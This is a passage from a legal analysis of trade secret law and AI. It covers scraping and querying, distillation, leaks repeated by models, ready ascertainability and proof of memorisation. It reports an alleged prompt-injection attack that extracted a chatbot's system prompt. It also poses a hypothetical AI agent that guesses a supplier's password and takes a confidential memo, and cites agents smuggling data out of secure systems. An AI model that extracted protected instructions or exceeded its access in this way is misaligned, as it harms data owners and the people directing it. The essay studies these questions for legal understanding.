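Suppose her employer instead runs a million queries aimed at finding the settings. If the queries go to a general-purpose model that has only public material, the number of queries shouldn't matter. This resembles running a million simulated experiments, and Newsom's reasoning about implied permission concerned the owner's own website. Wanting to discover a rival's secret doesn't make the method improper either, since anyone who reverse engineers a rival's product wants the same thing. In Case A, however, someone who writes prompts designed to bring out a leaked memo, and succeeds, has reason to know where the figures came from.

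The employer is also at greater risk if it sends the queries to the adhesive maker's website. Suppose the site has a calculator that predicts bond strength for any temperature, time and amount of additive. A bot that sends three queries a second could test a million combinations in about four days. A person taking a minute for each would need about eight years of full-time work, so this looks a lot like *Compulife*.

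But the same person could test the 10,000 most plausible combinations in about four weeks. A bot that tested only those would arguably have taken no more than the adhesive maker had implicitly allowed. Newsom's reasoning suits an enormous database much better than a secret of three numbers. The employer could also argue that it was reverse engineering a product that the adhesive maker had offered to everyone. That argument seems strong if the calculator had no usage limit and no terms forbidding bots.

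### Terms of use, false credentials and access barriers

Owners can often add such protections cheaply. Sprankling criticises Compulife for not making visitors accept terms that prohibited scraping, and thinks breaking such terms would clearly have been improper.

It is not settled that violating a website's terms is improper under trade secret law. Hrdy notes in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* that some courts treat a knowing violation as improper by definition, but she doubts that courts would read standard terms, which users can't negotiate, as creating a duty of confidentiality. It is also unclear whether such terms can turn lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation. A court might treat the violation only as a breach of contract, in which case the adhesive maker could generally sue only the party that accepted the terms. With a trade secret claim, it could also sue anyone who later uses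 the settings with reason to know that someone got them improperly.

False credentials make an owner's case much easier, because misrepresentation is on the statutory list of improper means. Rutstein had emailed Compulife as though he worked for one of its licensed customers, and the company sent him code that connected his websites to the database. The defendants argued that Compulife had been careless not to check his story. Brasher conceded that the company perhaps should have had a second authentication step, but held that lacking one didn't cancel out its other precautions.

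Getting around a password or a query limit is also strong evidence of improper means, and it may break anti-hacking laws. Compulife lost its claim under Florida's anti-hacking statute because it couldn't show that a technological barrier protected its data. It could still win its trade secret claim, which didn't require such a barrier.

A lawsuit by OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, involved all three kinds of protection. The public could ask the chatbot two questions a week. Medical professionals had unlimited access if they gave a licence number and accepted terms that prohibited reverse engineering. In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian company, in a federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway used someone else's medical identification number to get unlimited access, then used prompt injection to extract the chatbot's system prompt. Prompt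 injection means writing inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. OpenEvidence called the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the chatbot's answers, a "crown jewel". Its claims included misappropriation, breach of contract and unauthorised access to a computer.

Hrdy expected the trade secret claim to look very strong at first, but she asked how many prompts it had taken to extract the instructions. If a few were enough, the instructions might be readily ascertainable and therefore not a secret. Use of the borrowed identification number, if OpenEvidence could prove it, would be the simplest ground for finding improper means. Prompt injection alone is a harder case, because the user only types into a text box provided for that purpose and deceives no human. But Brasher called queries sent to a server "deceptive", which suggests that the absence of a deceived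 human might not protect a defendant.

OpenEvidence also sued Doximity over alleged prompt injection, and both Doximity and Pathway asked the court to dismiss the claims. Doximity then bought Pathway. According to Written Description, by 24 October 2025 OpenEvidence had dropped its case against Pathway and was continuing only against Doximity. The Pathway case therefore didn't settle whether prompt injection is improper.

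### Distillation

AI developers have a similar dispute among themselves about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to make it behave similarly. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model is controversial. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* recounts Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Elon Musk admitted in court, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his US company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

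A company that distils a rival's model can argue that it paid for a public service and studied how it worked, which is ordinary reverse engineering. The rival can reply that it chose not to release the model itself and that its terms forbid customers from using the outputs to build a competing one. The law firm Beck Reed Riden found no published decision that directly addresses this question, but thinks a court could easily find misappropriation by following *Compulife*.

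That comparison is imperfect because a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. Each insurance quote came from Compulife's secret database, so 43 million quotes made up a partial copy of it. A model's developer also gives answers to every customer. The developer would have to persuade a court that the secret is the model's ability to produce those answers, and that a competitor acquires this secret by training another model to give similar ones.

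The scale of the querying may not help the developer much either. If the alleged 16 million exchanges were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account had about 670 exchanges, which a person could manage. The fraudulent accounts are better evidence of improper means, since lying to get access can be improper even if it leads to only one exchange. A competitor that signed up under its own name would be much harder to sue for misappropriation, though it might still have broken its contract.

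Distillation may also be hard to prove. Musk testified that companies commonly use other AI systems to validate their own. Beck Reed Riden points out that both validation and distillation involve sending many structured queries and saving the outputs. The company whose model is queried can see the queries in its logs, but it can't tell whether the answers went into a training set or a performance test.

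### Agents that break in

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose the competitor tells an agent to research adhesive curing, and the agent finds a supplier's private portal, guesses the password and downloads the adhesive maker's memo. This is plausible, since a client alert on trade secret theft from the law firm Quinn Emanuel cites an account of agents that cooperated to smuggle information out of supposedly secure systems.

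An employee who did this would have committed electronic espionage. An AI agent isn't a "person" under trade secret law, so the adhesive maker has to attribute the break-in to someone who is. The obvious candidate is the competitor. The adhesive maker can argue that the agent was the competitor's tool, just as the aeroplane was the Christophers'.

This could be harsh, because part (i) of section 1839(5)(B) doesn't separately require knowledge that the means were improper. The competitor might therefore be liable for using the settings even if its instruction was innocent and it had no idea that the agent had guessed a password. A court could avoid that outcome by holding that a company "uses" improper means only if it chose them or knowingly accepted the risk.

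Alternatively, a court could compare the agent to a hired contractor. The *Compulife* defendants hired their hacker, and one of them watched her collect the data. Newsom found it hard to see how they could have lacked reason to know what she had done. But this part of the statute covers knowledge that came from a "person" who used improper means, and the agent isn't a person.

Under either approach, the outcome would probably depend on the competitor's instructions and records. The competitor's defence would be much weaker if it had told the agent to get the settings by any means, or if an employee had read a log showing the guessed password. A competitor that saw only the final answer would have a better defence, unless the same agent had broken into other systems before and the competitor had kept using it without restrictions.

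Several people at the competitor might share the liability. In *Compulife*, Rutstein's son had let his father use his insurance licence and register websites in his name. Brasher upheld the judgment against the son for the full amount, because under Florida law defendants who act together and cause a single injury are each liable for all of it, whatever their share of the blame. An employee who only provided the account that an AI agent used could face the same argument.

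### How jurors react to AI

Because "improper" has no precise definition, a lot depends on who applies it. *The AI Penalty in Trade Secret Law*, by Joseph Avery, Camilla Hrdy and Mike Schuster, used surveys to test how those people would be likely to react. According to Rutgers, where Hrdy teaches, respondents read about a competitor that extracted trade secrets from a company's website, either with AI or with a team of workers doing it manually. Of those who read the AI version, 73.3% would have held the competitor liable, compared with 60.3% of those who read the human version, a statistically significant difference. Rutgers says the results also suggest that jurors might award higher damages when a defendant used AI.

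Avery found a similar pattern in copyright. The University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants compared two identical works with an original they had allegedly copied. Participants judged the work attributed to AI significantly more infringing than the one attributed to a person.

Newsom thought that collecting Compulife's quotes manually was unlikely ever to be improper, yet 60.3% of respondents would have held the human team liable. AI raised that share by 13 percentage points. The surveys recorded individual opinions, and jury deliberation could make the effect larger or smaller.

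In Foley & Lardner's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, Pradhan doubts that researchers can neatly separate the AI label from everything it implies. Respondents in the experiment may have been reacting to automation in general rather than to AI. They may also have inferred intent, since a bot that fills in a form a million times is probably trying to take a database, unlike a person who fills it in ten times. A third version with an ordinary, non-AI bot would help to separate these explanations.

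Jessica Kaempf, quoted in Fenwick's *Can Jurors’ ‘Anti-AI Bias’ Affect Trade Secret Litigation?*, adds that the law's flexibility "cuts both ways" and that any bias will depend partly on how much a particular jury knows about technology. Hrdy cautions that the results don't mean jurors will always see AI use as improper. The results may also be a poor guide to case B, because the competitor in the study took the secrets from the owner's website, while the engineer only asked a chatbot a question.

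## Whether the information is still a secret once a model can state it

Whether a competitor used improper means matters only if the adhesive settings are still a trade secret. They could lose that status if a model passes on a leaked memo to too many people. They could also lose it without any leak, if AI makes the settings too easy to work out.

### Leaks on the internet

Film studios protected DVDs with a scrambling system called CSS. An industry body, DVD CCA, licensed it to manufacturers that promised to keep the details confidential. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS that could unscramble the discs appeared online. DVD CCA believed that a Norwegian had written it by reverse engineering a licensee's software, in breach of its terms. Lawyers for the film industry sent 66 takedown letters in November, and about 25 of the sites complied. By the time DVD CCA sued in late December,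 at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries had displayed the program or linked to it. Angry programmers then handed out copies at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

The trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. He worried that thieves would otherwise publish stolen secrets as quickly and widely as possible to put them beyond protection. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, appealed and won. In *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal accepted that a secret can survive being posted online if the posting is "sufficiently obscure or transient" that competitors, and others who could profit from the information, don't generally learn it. The posting of DeCSS was neither, since programmers around the world had been discussing how to crack CSS since at least July, and news sites were telling readers about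 the free download by early November.

The court considered secrecy on two dates. If CSS was already public knowledge when Bunner posted DeCSS, he had disclosed no secret, even if he knew that someone had obtained it improperly. If it had become public by the time the trial judge made his order, the order had no secret to protect. DVD CCA had no evidence of when Bunner posted the program, so it couldn't show that CSS was still secret then. The decision is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because the court required especially convincing evidence for an order that restricted speech, and it was ruling on a preliminary injunction rather than the final merits.

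A thief can't escape liability by publishing what he stole. The court distinguished *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), which held that the original wrongdoer still owes damages after the secret is out, even though everyone else may be free to copy it. But the court shared a concern that a federal judge raised in a 1995 case about Church of Scientology documents posted online. The judge warned that an anonymous or penniless user could destroy a valuable secret and leave the owner with nobody to collect damages from.

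### When a model repeats the leak

In case A, if the model gives one engineer the leaked settings, the settings aren't generally known, because the rest of the trade still doesn't have them. It is harder to say how many such answers would make them generally known.

Suppose 1,000 adhesive engineers each ask the model five times about curing. If the settings appear in one answer in 10,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 answers contains them. If they appear in half of all answers, about 97% of the engineers will see them at least once. A court that asked only whether the model can state the settings would treat these two cases alike, even though the first resembles an obscure posting and the second a reference book.

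A model can keep information available for longer than most postings do. A forum can delete the memo within a day, but a model trained on it may keep giving the settings for a year. But anyone who found the memo on the forum would have seen whose it was and what it was for, whereas an engineer who asks a model five times and gets five different temperatures has no reason to pick 184 °C. When deciding whether a publication had ended a secret, the California Court of Appeal asked whether the information had kept its value to the owner. If nobody recognises the right answer and competitors keep selling a weaker adhesive, the settings have kept nearly all of their value.

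This can change quickly. If one engineer tries 184 °C for 11 minutes, finds that it works and says so on a trade forum, other engineers then have both the numbers and a reason to believe them. DeCSS was in the technology news about a month after it was first posted. Later models may also train on the forum discussion, and they would probably give the settings more often because repetition makes memorization more likely.

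The adhesive maker could then be unable to recover its loss. In the earlier timeline, the developer isn't liable for outputs before the January letter. If those outputs made the settings generally known, the settings were no longer secret when the letter arrived, so the developer isn't liable for later outputs either. *Underwater Storage* doesn't help the adhesive maker, because it applies to people who misappropriated the secret, and the developer hadn't. The technician who leaked the memo is still liable but probably can't pay for the loss of a product's main advantage.

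*Bunner* also shows why records matter. The adhesive maker would need to show how often and on what dates the model gave the settings. It would also have to be careful about what it says in public, since a complaint that quotes the three numbers could do more damage than the model had.

### Owners who type in their own secrets

Some owners give their secrets to a chatbot themselves. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, claimed that OpenAI had commercialised ideas she developed while using ChatGPT, including a companion device called the "Soul Shard" and a framework for AI agents that work together. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed her case, *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, and did not allow her to amend her complaint. She hadn't alleged any reasonable measures to keep her ideas secret, and she had shared them with OpenAI by developing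 them in ChatGPT.

Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of her outputs. The judge answered that owning an idea doesn't make it secret. She also argued that the terms were an unfair contract that she'd had no power to negotiate. The judge thought this was irrelevant too, because the statute requires her to have protected the information. She had accepted the terms, whether or not they were enforceable against her.

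The judge relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) for the rule that a secret ends when its owner gives it to people with no duty to protect it. Monsanto had submitted health and safety data about its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, and objected when Congress allowed the agency to use and disclose the data. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had no constitutional claim over data it submitted after 1978, when the law already set out what the agency could do with it. But the law had guaranteed confidentiality for much of the data submitted between 1972 and 1978, and Monsanto could claim compensation if the government broke that guarantee. So the decision, which ended Trinidad's claim, also supports an owner who shares a secret under a promise of confidentiality.

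That is roughly the difference between consumer and enterprise terms. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*, Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on a customer's data or disclosing it to others, much as a consultant's confidentiality agreement would. Its consumer terms offered no such protection in *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in which the defendant claimed legal privilege over about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. Judge Rakoff rejected the claim, partly because the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties. *Heppner* is only an analogy, because legal privilege has its own requirements, such as the involvement of a lawyer. No court seems to have decided whether an enterprise licence alone counts as a reasonable measure,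 and the IPWatchdog article predicts that courts will also look at the owner's other precautions.

IPWatchdog also concludes that putting confidential information into a public AI tool without safeguards is legally the same as making it public. That goes further than *Trinidad*, where the plaintiff was suing the company she had given her ideas to and described no precautions at all. Suppose one of the adhesive maker's technicians breaks a clear company rule and pastes the settings into a personal chatbot account. The settings are now on a provider's servers, but no competitor has learned them, and the company's precautions may still have been reasonable even though one of them failed. If a burglar later stole the settings from the restricted file, it would be strange for that one conversation to excuse him from trade secret liability.

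### What counts as readily ascertainable

In case B nothing leaked, but a model can derive the settings from public material. If people in the trade could do this easily enough, the settings are "readily ascertainable" and so aren't a trade secret. Anyone the adhesive maker sues could then use this argument, including someone who got the settings from a disloyal employee.

Most courts look at the time, effort and expense that somebody else would need. Graves considers *Amoco v. Laird*, a 1993 decision of the Indiana Supreme Court, the fullest discussion of this test. Amoco had made a map of likely oil fields after extensive research and travel. The court held that information is protected if duplicating it takes a "substantial investment" of time, expense or effort, and that the owner doesn't have to show that duplication is impossible. Courts have applied this kind of test to very different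 amounts of work:

| Information | What it took to get it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock feed supplement (South Dakota, 1997) | 20 minutes with a microscope, or up to five days and about $27 for chemical analysis | Not a secret |
| Spreadsheet for pricing repair jobs (Illinois, 2007) | Two to three days | Not a secret |
| Product design (Michigan, 1974) | At least 30 hours and perhaps four months | Not readily ascertainable |
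| Motor data from public manuals and the internet (Indiana, 2004) | At least 1,892 hours over more than seven years | Not readily ascertainable |

In the motor case, the court counted the hours the owner had spent. This was a reasonable guide when a competitor would have had to do the same work by hand, but it is a poor one if software can now read the same manuals in an afternoon. A federal court in Virginia took a better approach in 2012, when it said that an owner can't win, however much it spent, if the information is in fact quite easy to get.

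Under the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, as Sprankling quotes it, "the theoretical possibility of reconstructing the secret" from scattered published references doesn't by itself make information readily ascertainable. That possibility is no longer theoretical if a model with web access can combine such references in minutes.

Many technical secrets are combinations of public elements. Anyone can read that adhesives cure at high temperatures, that longer cures can help and that this additive exists, but the adhesive maker's secret is that these three particular values work together. Courts protect such combinations if the elements form a unified whole that others can't easily put together. The Seventh Circuit, for example, protected 3M's process for assembling cardboard boxes even though some of the information in it was public. But a court rejected a claim to a baseball speed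 display that combined a radar gun, a console and a screen, because all three were on the market and many stadiums already had similar displays.

Graves would treat elements that appear throughout a field's publications and products as a "toolbox" that anyone may draw on. He is especially suspicious of owners who list what their product shares with a competitor's, leave out the differences and call the list a secret. AI will probably make this kind of claim harder to sustain, because a defendant can have a model search thousands of products and papers for the same elements. The toolbox argument is weaker against exact numbers, because a toolbox that contains every temperature from 150 to 199 °C gives no reason to choose 184 °C.

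### Whether AI should set the standard

Sprankling argues that courts will eventually judge ready ascertainability by what AI can find rather than what a person can. His example is a fireworks seller's list of potential customers, which a court protected partly because compiling it took hundreds of hours of cold-calling. He thinks an AI system could now produce a similar list quickly, and another system with the same training and data could presumably reproduce it from the same prompt. The list would then no longer be a secret. He expects some price data, business methods and computer code to lose protection in the same way, and even the Coca-Cola formula to lose it if a model could easily reconstruct it.

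The general argument is convincing because the statutory test is what other people could ascertain, and people in most trades now have AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* points out that online maps and other advances have already made readily ascertainable some information that owners could once conceal. Courts have considered what a skilled person could work out as well as what a person could look up. In 2023, a Texas appeal court upheld a jury's finding that a combination of parts in an underwater oil system was readily ascertainable. The evidence included testimony that a skilled engineer could have arrived at it independently.

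The Coca-Cola example is still speculation, and the fireworks example is weaker than it looks. A model can easily list businesses that might buy fireworks, but cold-calling also shows which of them are interested, and that may not have been published anywhere. A federal court in Illinois rejected a similar argument about search engines in 2022. A departing employee had photographed documents that named the decision-makers at his employer's clients, and the defence said that anyone could find such people online. The judge held that being able to locate important people in the industry didn't make this employer's own contacts readily ascertainable.

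Camilla Hrdy and Sharon Sandeen wrote in 2021 that the readily ascertainable requirement extends what counts as public well beyond what people already understand. On her blog Written Description, Hrdy says that when someone uses ChatGPT to find another company's secrets, the first question is whether AI has made the information readily ascertainable. If it has, a court never needs to decide whether the person used improper means.

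The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend is more confident about existing law and expects the usual legal elements to keep protecting valuable business information. It is reassured by how trade secret law has developed over the past fifty years. This view is compatible with much of what Sprankling says, because the law could survive in its present form even if many individual secrets failed its test. Secrets that depend on unpublished facts, such as customers' negotiated prices or the results of failed experiments, should be much safer than secrets that someone could assemble from published facts.

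As of April 2026, no reported decision had directly addressed the question, according to IPWatchdog, which expects courts to treat AI much like other ways of searching public sources. It also mentions an argument that losing some secrets would be good, since information that AI can easily find in public sources may not deserve protection. That is fair for a customer list that anyone could compile, but less so for the adhesive maker if the model succeeds only because it's very good at chemistry, since the company did real research that others can now avoid.

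Graves's definition would help the adhesive maker, because it depends on what people in the field would recognise in the public sources, not on how long a search takes. If the patent gives the temperature, the datasheet gives the time and a paper gives the amount of additive, a chemist who saw all three would recognise the settings. If a model has to calculate the temperature from reaction rates, the chemist might read every source without recognising 184 as the temperature. Under this definition, AI threatens secrets whose parts are already in print much more than secrets that somebody still has to infer. But the DTSA refers to information that others could ascertain through any proper means, which include independent derivation, so a court could reasonably count easily inferred information as ascertainable too.

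It also matters who can use the AI. A model that its developer has never released doesn't make anything readily ascertainable to adhesive manufacturers. Sprankling thinks that an owner who used AI to create a secret may have to prove that no public system would produce the same thing from a similar prompt. Evidence that the secret took a very long and complex prompt to produce would help the owner. He also notes that only a court can declare a secret readily ascertainable, so many secrets that would fail the test will stay protected because nobody challenges them.

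### States that treat it as a defence

Under the DTSA and most state laws, the owner has to prove that its information isn't readily ascertainable. California removed this requirement after its state bar's intellectual property lawyers objected that defendants would argue in almost every case that they could have found the secret in a literature search. Defendants there can still argue as a defence that the information was readily ascertainable, but they have to prove it. Illinois and Oregon also left the requirement out, although Graves shows that Illinois courts apply something similar anyway. Nebraska dropped the word "readily", so information is unprotected there if others can ascertain it by proper means. AI could harm owners most in Nebraska, because even a slow and expensive derivation might be enough to end protection.

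Courts disagree about whether defendants can rely on public sources they didn't use to get the information. In *MEI-GSR Holdings v. Peppermill Casinos* (2018), the Nevada Supreme Court held that even a defendant who used improper means may show that the information was readily ascertainable to others. In *Masimo v. True Wearables*, a federal court in California refused to let a defendant rely on two conference papers that its expert had found for the lawsuit, because the defendant hadn't learned the information from them. The judge feared that companies would otherwise steal first and look for public sources later. Graves thinks the *Masimo* ruling is wrong because whether a secret exists is a separate question from how the defendant got the information, and California's model jury instructions support his view.

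This disagreement could decide case C. A developer whose model took the settings from the memo can't claim to have derived them independently. In Nevada, it could still argue that the settings were so easy to derive that they were never a secret, or had stopped being one, but *Masimo* rules out that argument. The Nevada rule fits the wording of most statutes better, but as models improve, it could gradually excuse companies that did copy.

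### The $400,000 secret

Suppose the adhesive maker spent 14 months and $400,000 testing all 10,000 plausible combinations of temperature, time and additive, at $40 a test. A competitor later spends $300 on a model, which reads the public literature and suggests 500 combinations. Testing them all costs another $20,000, and one of them is 184 °C, 11 minutes and 0.7% additive. The competitor has spent about 5% of what the adhesive maker did and, if it tests at the same pace, needs about three weeks.

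The model may not have ascertained anything. A printed table of all 10,000 combinations would also contain the right one, and nobody would call that a disclosure of the secret. A random list of 500 would contain it 5% of the time. If the model can reliably produce a list of 500 that includes the right combination, it removes 95% of the laboratory work. The competitor ascertains the settings when its tests single out the right combination, so the cost of testing has to count.

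Three weeks and $20,300 is much more than the feed supplement took and much less than the motor data, and a court could go either way. Cheaper models would barely affect the result, because nearly 99% of the cost is laboratory work. But if a model reliably ranks the right combination among its first ten suggestions, the competitor needs only $400 of tests, for a total of $700 and less than a day in the laboratory, and the settings look readily ascertainable. If each test instead takes a month of ageing and costs $2,000, checking the list of 500 would cost $1 million, and the settings should still be protected.

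These figures are easy to manipulate if the person running the model already knows the answer. The competitor's expert might choose the right patent, suggest a narrow range of temperatures, or try ten prompts and report only the one that worked. Suppose each of those ten prompts produced a list of 500 combinations, with no overlap. Someone who didn't know which list was right might have to test all ten, at a cost of $203,000 including the model. The ten lists would also cover half of all the combinations, so there would be a 50% chance that one of them contained the right answer even if the combinations were picked at random.

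A fairer test would give the problem to chemists who know what the adhesive is for but not how its maker cures it, with a fixed budget and a record of every attempt. The model must not have trained on the memo, or its success would not show what can be worked out from public sources. A federal court in California faced a similar problem in a 1999 semiconductor case, where it restricted the testimony of an expert who had read only the publications that lawyers had selected for him. The adhesive maker's expert could cheat too, by using a weak model or bad prompts, so both sides could benefit from a blind test.

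A court also has to choose the right date for the test. A 1979 draft of the UTSA referred to whether information was readily ascertainable "at the time of alleged misappropriation", but the drafters left that section out of the final text. The two dates in *Bunner* suggest using a different date for each remedy. For damages, a court should ask whether people could easily have derived the settings with the models available at the time of the defendant's disclosure or use, and for an order against future disclosure, whether they can do so now. If a competitor stole the settings in 2024 and models could easily derive them by 2027, the competitor should still pay damages for what it did in 2024, but a permanent injunction would make little sense.

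A demonstration with a 2027 model therefore proves very little about 2024, and the older model may no longer be available to test. Competitors' results may be better evidence. In *Water Services v. Tesco Chemicals* (1969), the Fifth Circuit protected the design of a water purification system partly because no competitor had duplicated it in its four years on the market. If adhesive manufacturers have had good models for two years and still sell a weaker product, the settings probably weren't easy to find.

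## Proving whether an output came from memory or from derivation

If the adhesive settings are still secret, the adhesive maker has to show that the model took them from the leaked memo. A court can't tell this from the three numbers in the answer alone, so the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof and how much the court will infer from indirect evidence.

### Who has to prove what

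"Burden of proof" can refer to two duties. The first is to persuade the judge or jury, and the side with this duty loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. It stays with the same side throughout the trial. The second is to produce some evidence on a point or risk losing on it, and this duty can pass back and forth between the sides.

The California Court of Appeal distinguished between the two in *Sargent Fletcher, Inc. v. Able Corp* (2003). Sargent Fletcher made systems for refuelling aircraft in flight. It gave Able confidential designs so that Able could help update one of these systems. After the companies parted, Able won an Air Force contract to build a replacement. Sargent Fletcher argued that Able, having seen the secrets and built a similar system, should have to prove that it had worked independently. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury that Able had this burden, and the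 jury found that Able had access to at least one secret but hadn't used any.

The appeal court agreed with the judge. It called use and non-use "opposite sides of the same coin", so the owner has to persuade the jury that the defendant didn't derive the information independently. But once the owner shows access and a matching design, a defendant that offers no evidence is likely to lose. The Third Circuit divided the duties the same way in *Moore v. Kulicke & Soffa*. Many other courts don't make clear which duty they mean, according to Mondaq's *Burden of Proof and the Defense of Independent Development*.

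In case C, the adhesive maker would show that the memo was in the training data and that the output matches it. The developer would then need evidence that the model derived the settings itself. The law firm Finnegan says an advantage of this defence is that the defendant can rely on its own documents and files. A chemist who derived the settings would have a laboratory notebook, but a developer may have no record of how its model produced one of millions of answers.

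Courts occasionally shift the burden of proof to the defendant when a plaintiff couldn't otherwise prove its case. In *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters fired and the injured man couldn't tell whose shot had hit him, so each hunter had to prove that it wasn't his. The California Court of Appeal wouldn't extend this rule to trade secrets, because owners can demand the defendant's records and hire experts to interpret them. That reasoning works if an AI developer has kept its training data, but an owner would have a better argument if the developer had thrown the data away. The court also mentioned a case in which a hotel had to disprove causation because its failure to provide a lifeguard had left the victims' family without a witness. However, the hotel had broken a statute, and a developer may have had no duty to keep the data.

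Under the DTSA, the owner must prove that its information was not readily ascertainable, and this burden can also decide a case, as the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) shows. Three engineers left Comet, which makes components used in chip manufacturing, for its competitor XP. They took thousands of confidential files and delivered complete designs in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, but the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. Judge Bumatay dissented. He agreed the instruction was wrong but thought the evidence against XP was so strong that the jury would have reached the same verdict anyway.

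The majority held that the jury had to decide what XP or others could have reverse engineered, regardless of what XP actually did. It treated the *Masimo* rule, which stops defendants from relying on public sources they didn't use, as a California rule that doesn't apply to federal claims. A developer whose model copied the memo could therefore still defeat a federal claim in California if the adhesive maker can't show that the settings were hard to derive.

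### Describing the secret to an AI company

An owner suing under California law must identify its secret with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand the defendant's documents. The Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* in August 2025 that the DTSA has no such rule. Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision Concerning Identification of Trade Secrets* (2025) explains that the trial judge had wrongly struck out secrets as too vague during discovery. The appeal court treated adequate identification as a question of fact, which a jury may have to answer. Patently-O's *Quintara Clarifies — and Complicates — Trade Secret Identification Under the DTSA* (2025) criticises this for creating uncertainty about how judges should manage such cases.

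After *Quintara*, trade secret owners in California had a reason to bring only federal claims. *Comet* gives them a reason to keep their state claims as well, because under state law the defendant has to prove that the secret was readily ascertainable. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* asks whether that advantage is worth the state-law requirement to identify the secret early. For the adhesive maker it probably is, because it can easily identify three numbers, but would need expensive expert evidence to prove that nobody could readily derive them.

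Under either law, the owner eventually has to say specifically what the secret is. *Untangling The Legal Complexities Of Trade Secrets And AI* (Lerner and Passamaneck, 2024) describes a Texas case in which a federal court rejected secrets defined by what they achieved, or by terms like "machine learning". "Our optimal curing process" would probably fail too. The self-driving company WeRide was able to describe its secret source code by explaining, over 20 pages, what each part did. The adhesive maker can't do this, because any precise description of its settings gives away the whole secret.

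The plaintiff doesn't have to publish the numbers in its complaint, but it eventually has to give them to the defendant, whose product answers the public's questions about adhesives. Courts limit this disclosure through protective orders, which often let only outside lawyers and experts see the most sensitive material. In the Texas Business Court's *UniMachts Global v. AYR Energy* (2026), the judge wouldn't let the plaintiffs' lawyers share protected documents even with another firm's lawyers.

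Even under a protective order, somebody has to search the training data for the settings, and a search typed into the developer's systems may leave the numbers in its logs. Replacing the numbers with a cryptographic hash, a standard way to check for a match without revealing the original, would do little good because a computer could hash every plausible combination in less than a second and see which one matched. It would be safer for an independent expert to search an isolated copy of the data.

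The adhesive maker should also deposit its description with the court before anyone tests the model. Otherwise, if the model answered "182 °C for 12 minutes", the maker might claim that its secret was a range that included both figures. Graves distrusts claims tailored in this way.

### Inferring use from indirect evidence

Owners seldom have direct evidence that a defendant used their secret, so courts infer use from access and similarity. The similarity has to be in features that point to the secret. According to a LexBlog summary, the question in *Allergan v. Revance*, a dispute about a Botox competitor, was whether the product's unique features resembled the secrets. The California Court of Appeal lists other signs of use, such as a defendant choosing the owner's configuration when many others were possible, or finishing sooner than trial and error would allow.

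The speed of a competitor's development was important evidence in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (N.D. Cal. 2019). Huang, WeRide's head of hardware, copied files to a USB device shortly before leaving. Ten weeks after his last day, a competitor that had hired him showed a video of a car driving itself, stopping for pedestrians and overtaking slower vehicles. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in ten weeks. The competitor had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof. The expert said this position was unusual and had no inherent benefit, but that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. Judge Edward Davila, who is now hearing Apple's case against OpenAI, granted a preliminary injunction.

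Speed is much weaker evidence when the source is a model, which answers in seconds whether it remembers or calculates. A better test is how well the model solves similar problems. An expert could prepare ten new adhesives, find their best settings in a laboratory and ask the model for them. If the model fails on all ten but gives the adhesive maker's settings exactly, memory is the more likely explanation. The equivalent of the radar would be a detail that makes sense only in the adhesive maker's factory, such as an instruction about a second oven when the engineer has said she has only one.

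Copied mistakes are even stronger evidence. In *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd* (Northern District of California, 2015), Autodesk alleged that a competitor's drawing program had the same bugs as its own. For example, when a user tried to colour in a clover and its surrounding petals, both programs coloured only the petals. Judge Davila let the case continue, and held that Autodesk didn't have to explain how the defendants got its code, since only they would know. Autodesk (2015) later announced a settlement, after the competitor discovered that an employee had improperly used Autodesk's material.

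Suppose the adhesive maker cures for 11 minutes only because its conveyor belt can't run any faster, and 9 minutes would be enough. Chemistry alone wouldn't point to 11 minutes, so that figure in a model's output would be evidence of copying. An output that repeated a misprint from the memo would be stronger evidence. A match on 184 °C is weaker evidence if that is simply the best temperature for this adhesive.

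In September 2026, a Texas appeal court found too little similarity between the two companies' labelling in *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*. CreateAI, which had developed self-driving trucks, claimed that its system for labelling road images was a trade secret. Its neural networks needed people to label huge numbers of images by hand. Bot Auto, founded by CreateAI's former chief executive, used a transformer, a different type of network that needed far fewer labels. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, reports that both companies used "red" and "green" categories. The court held that this overlap didn't show Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed system, which would have been of little use to it anyway.

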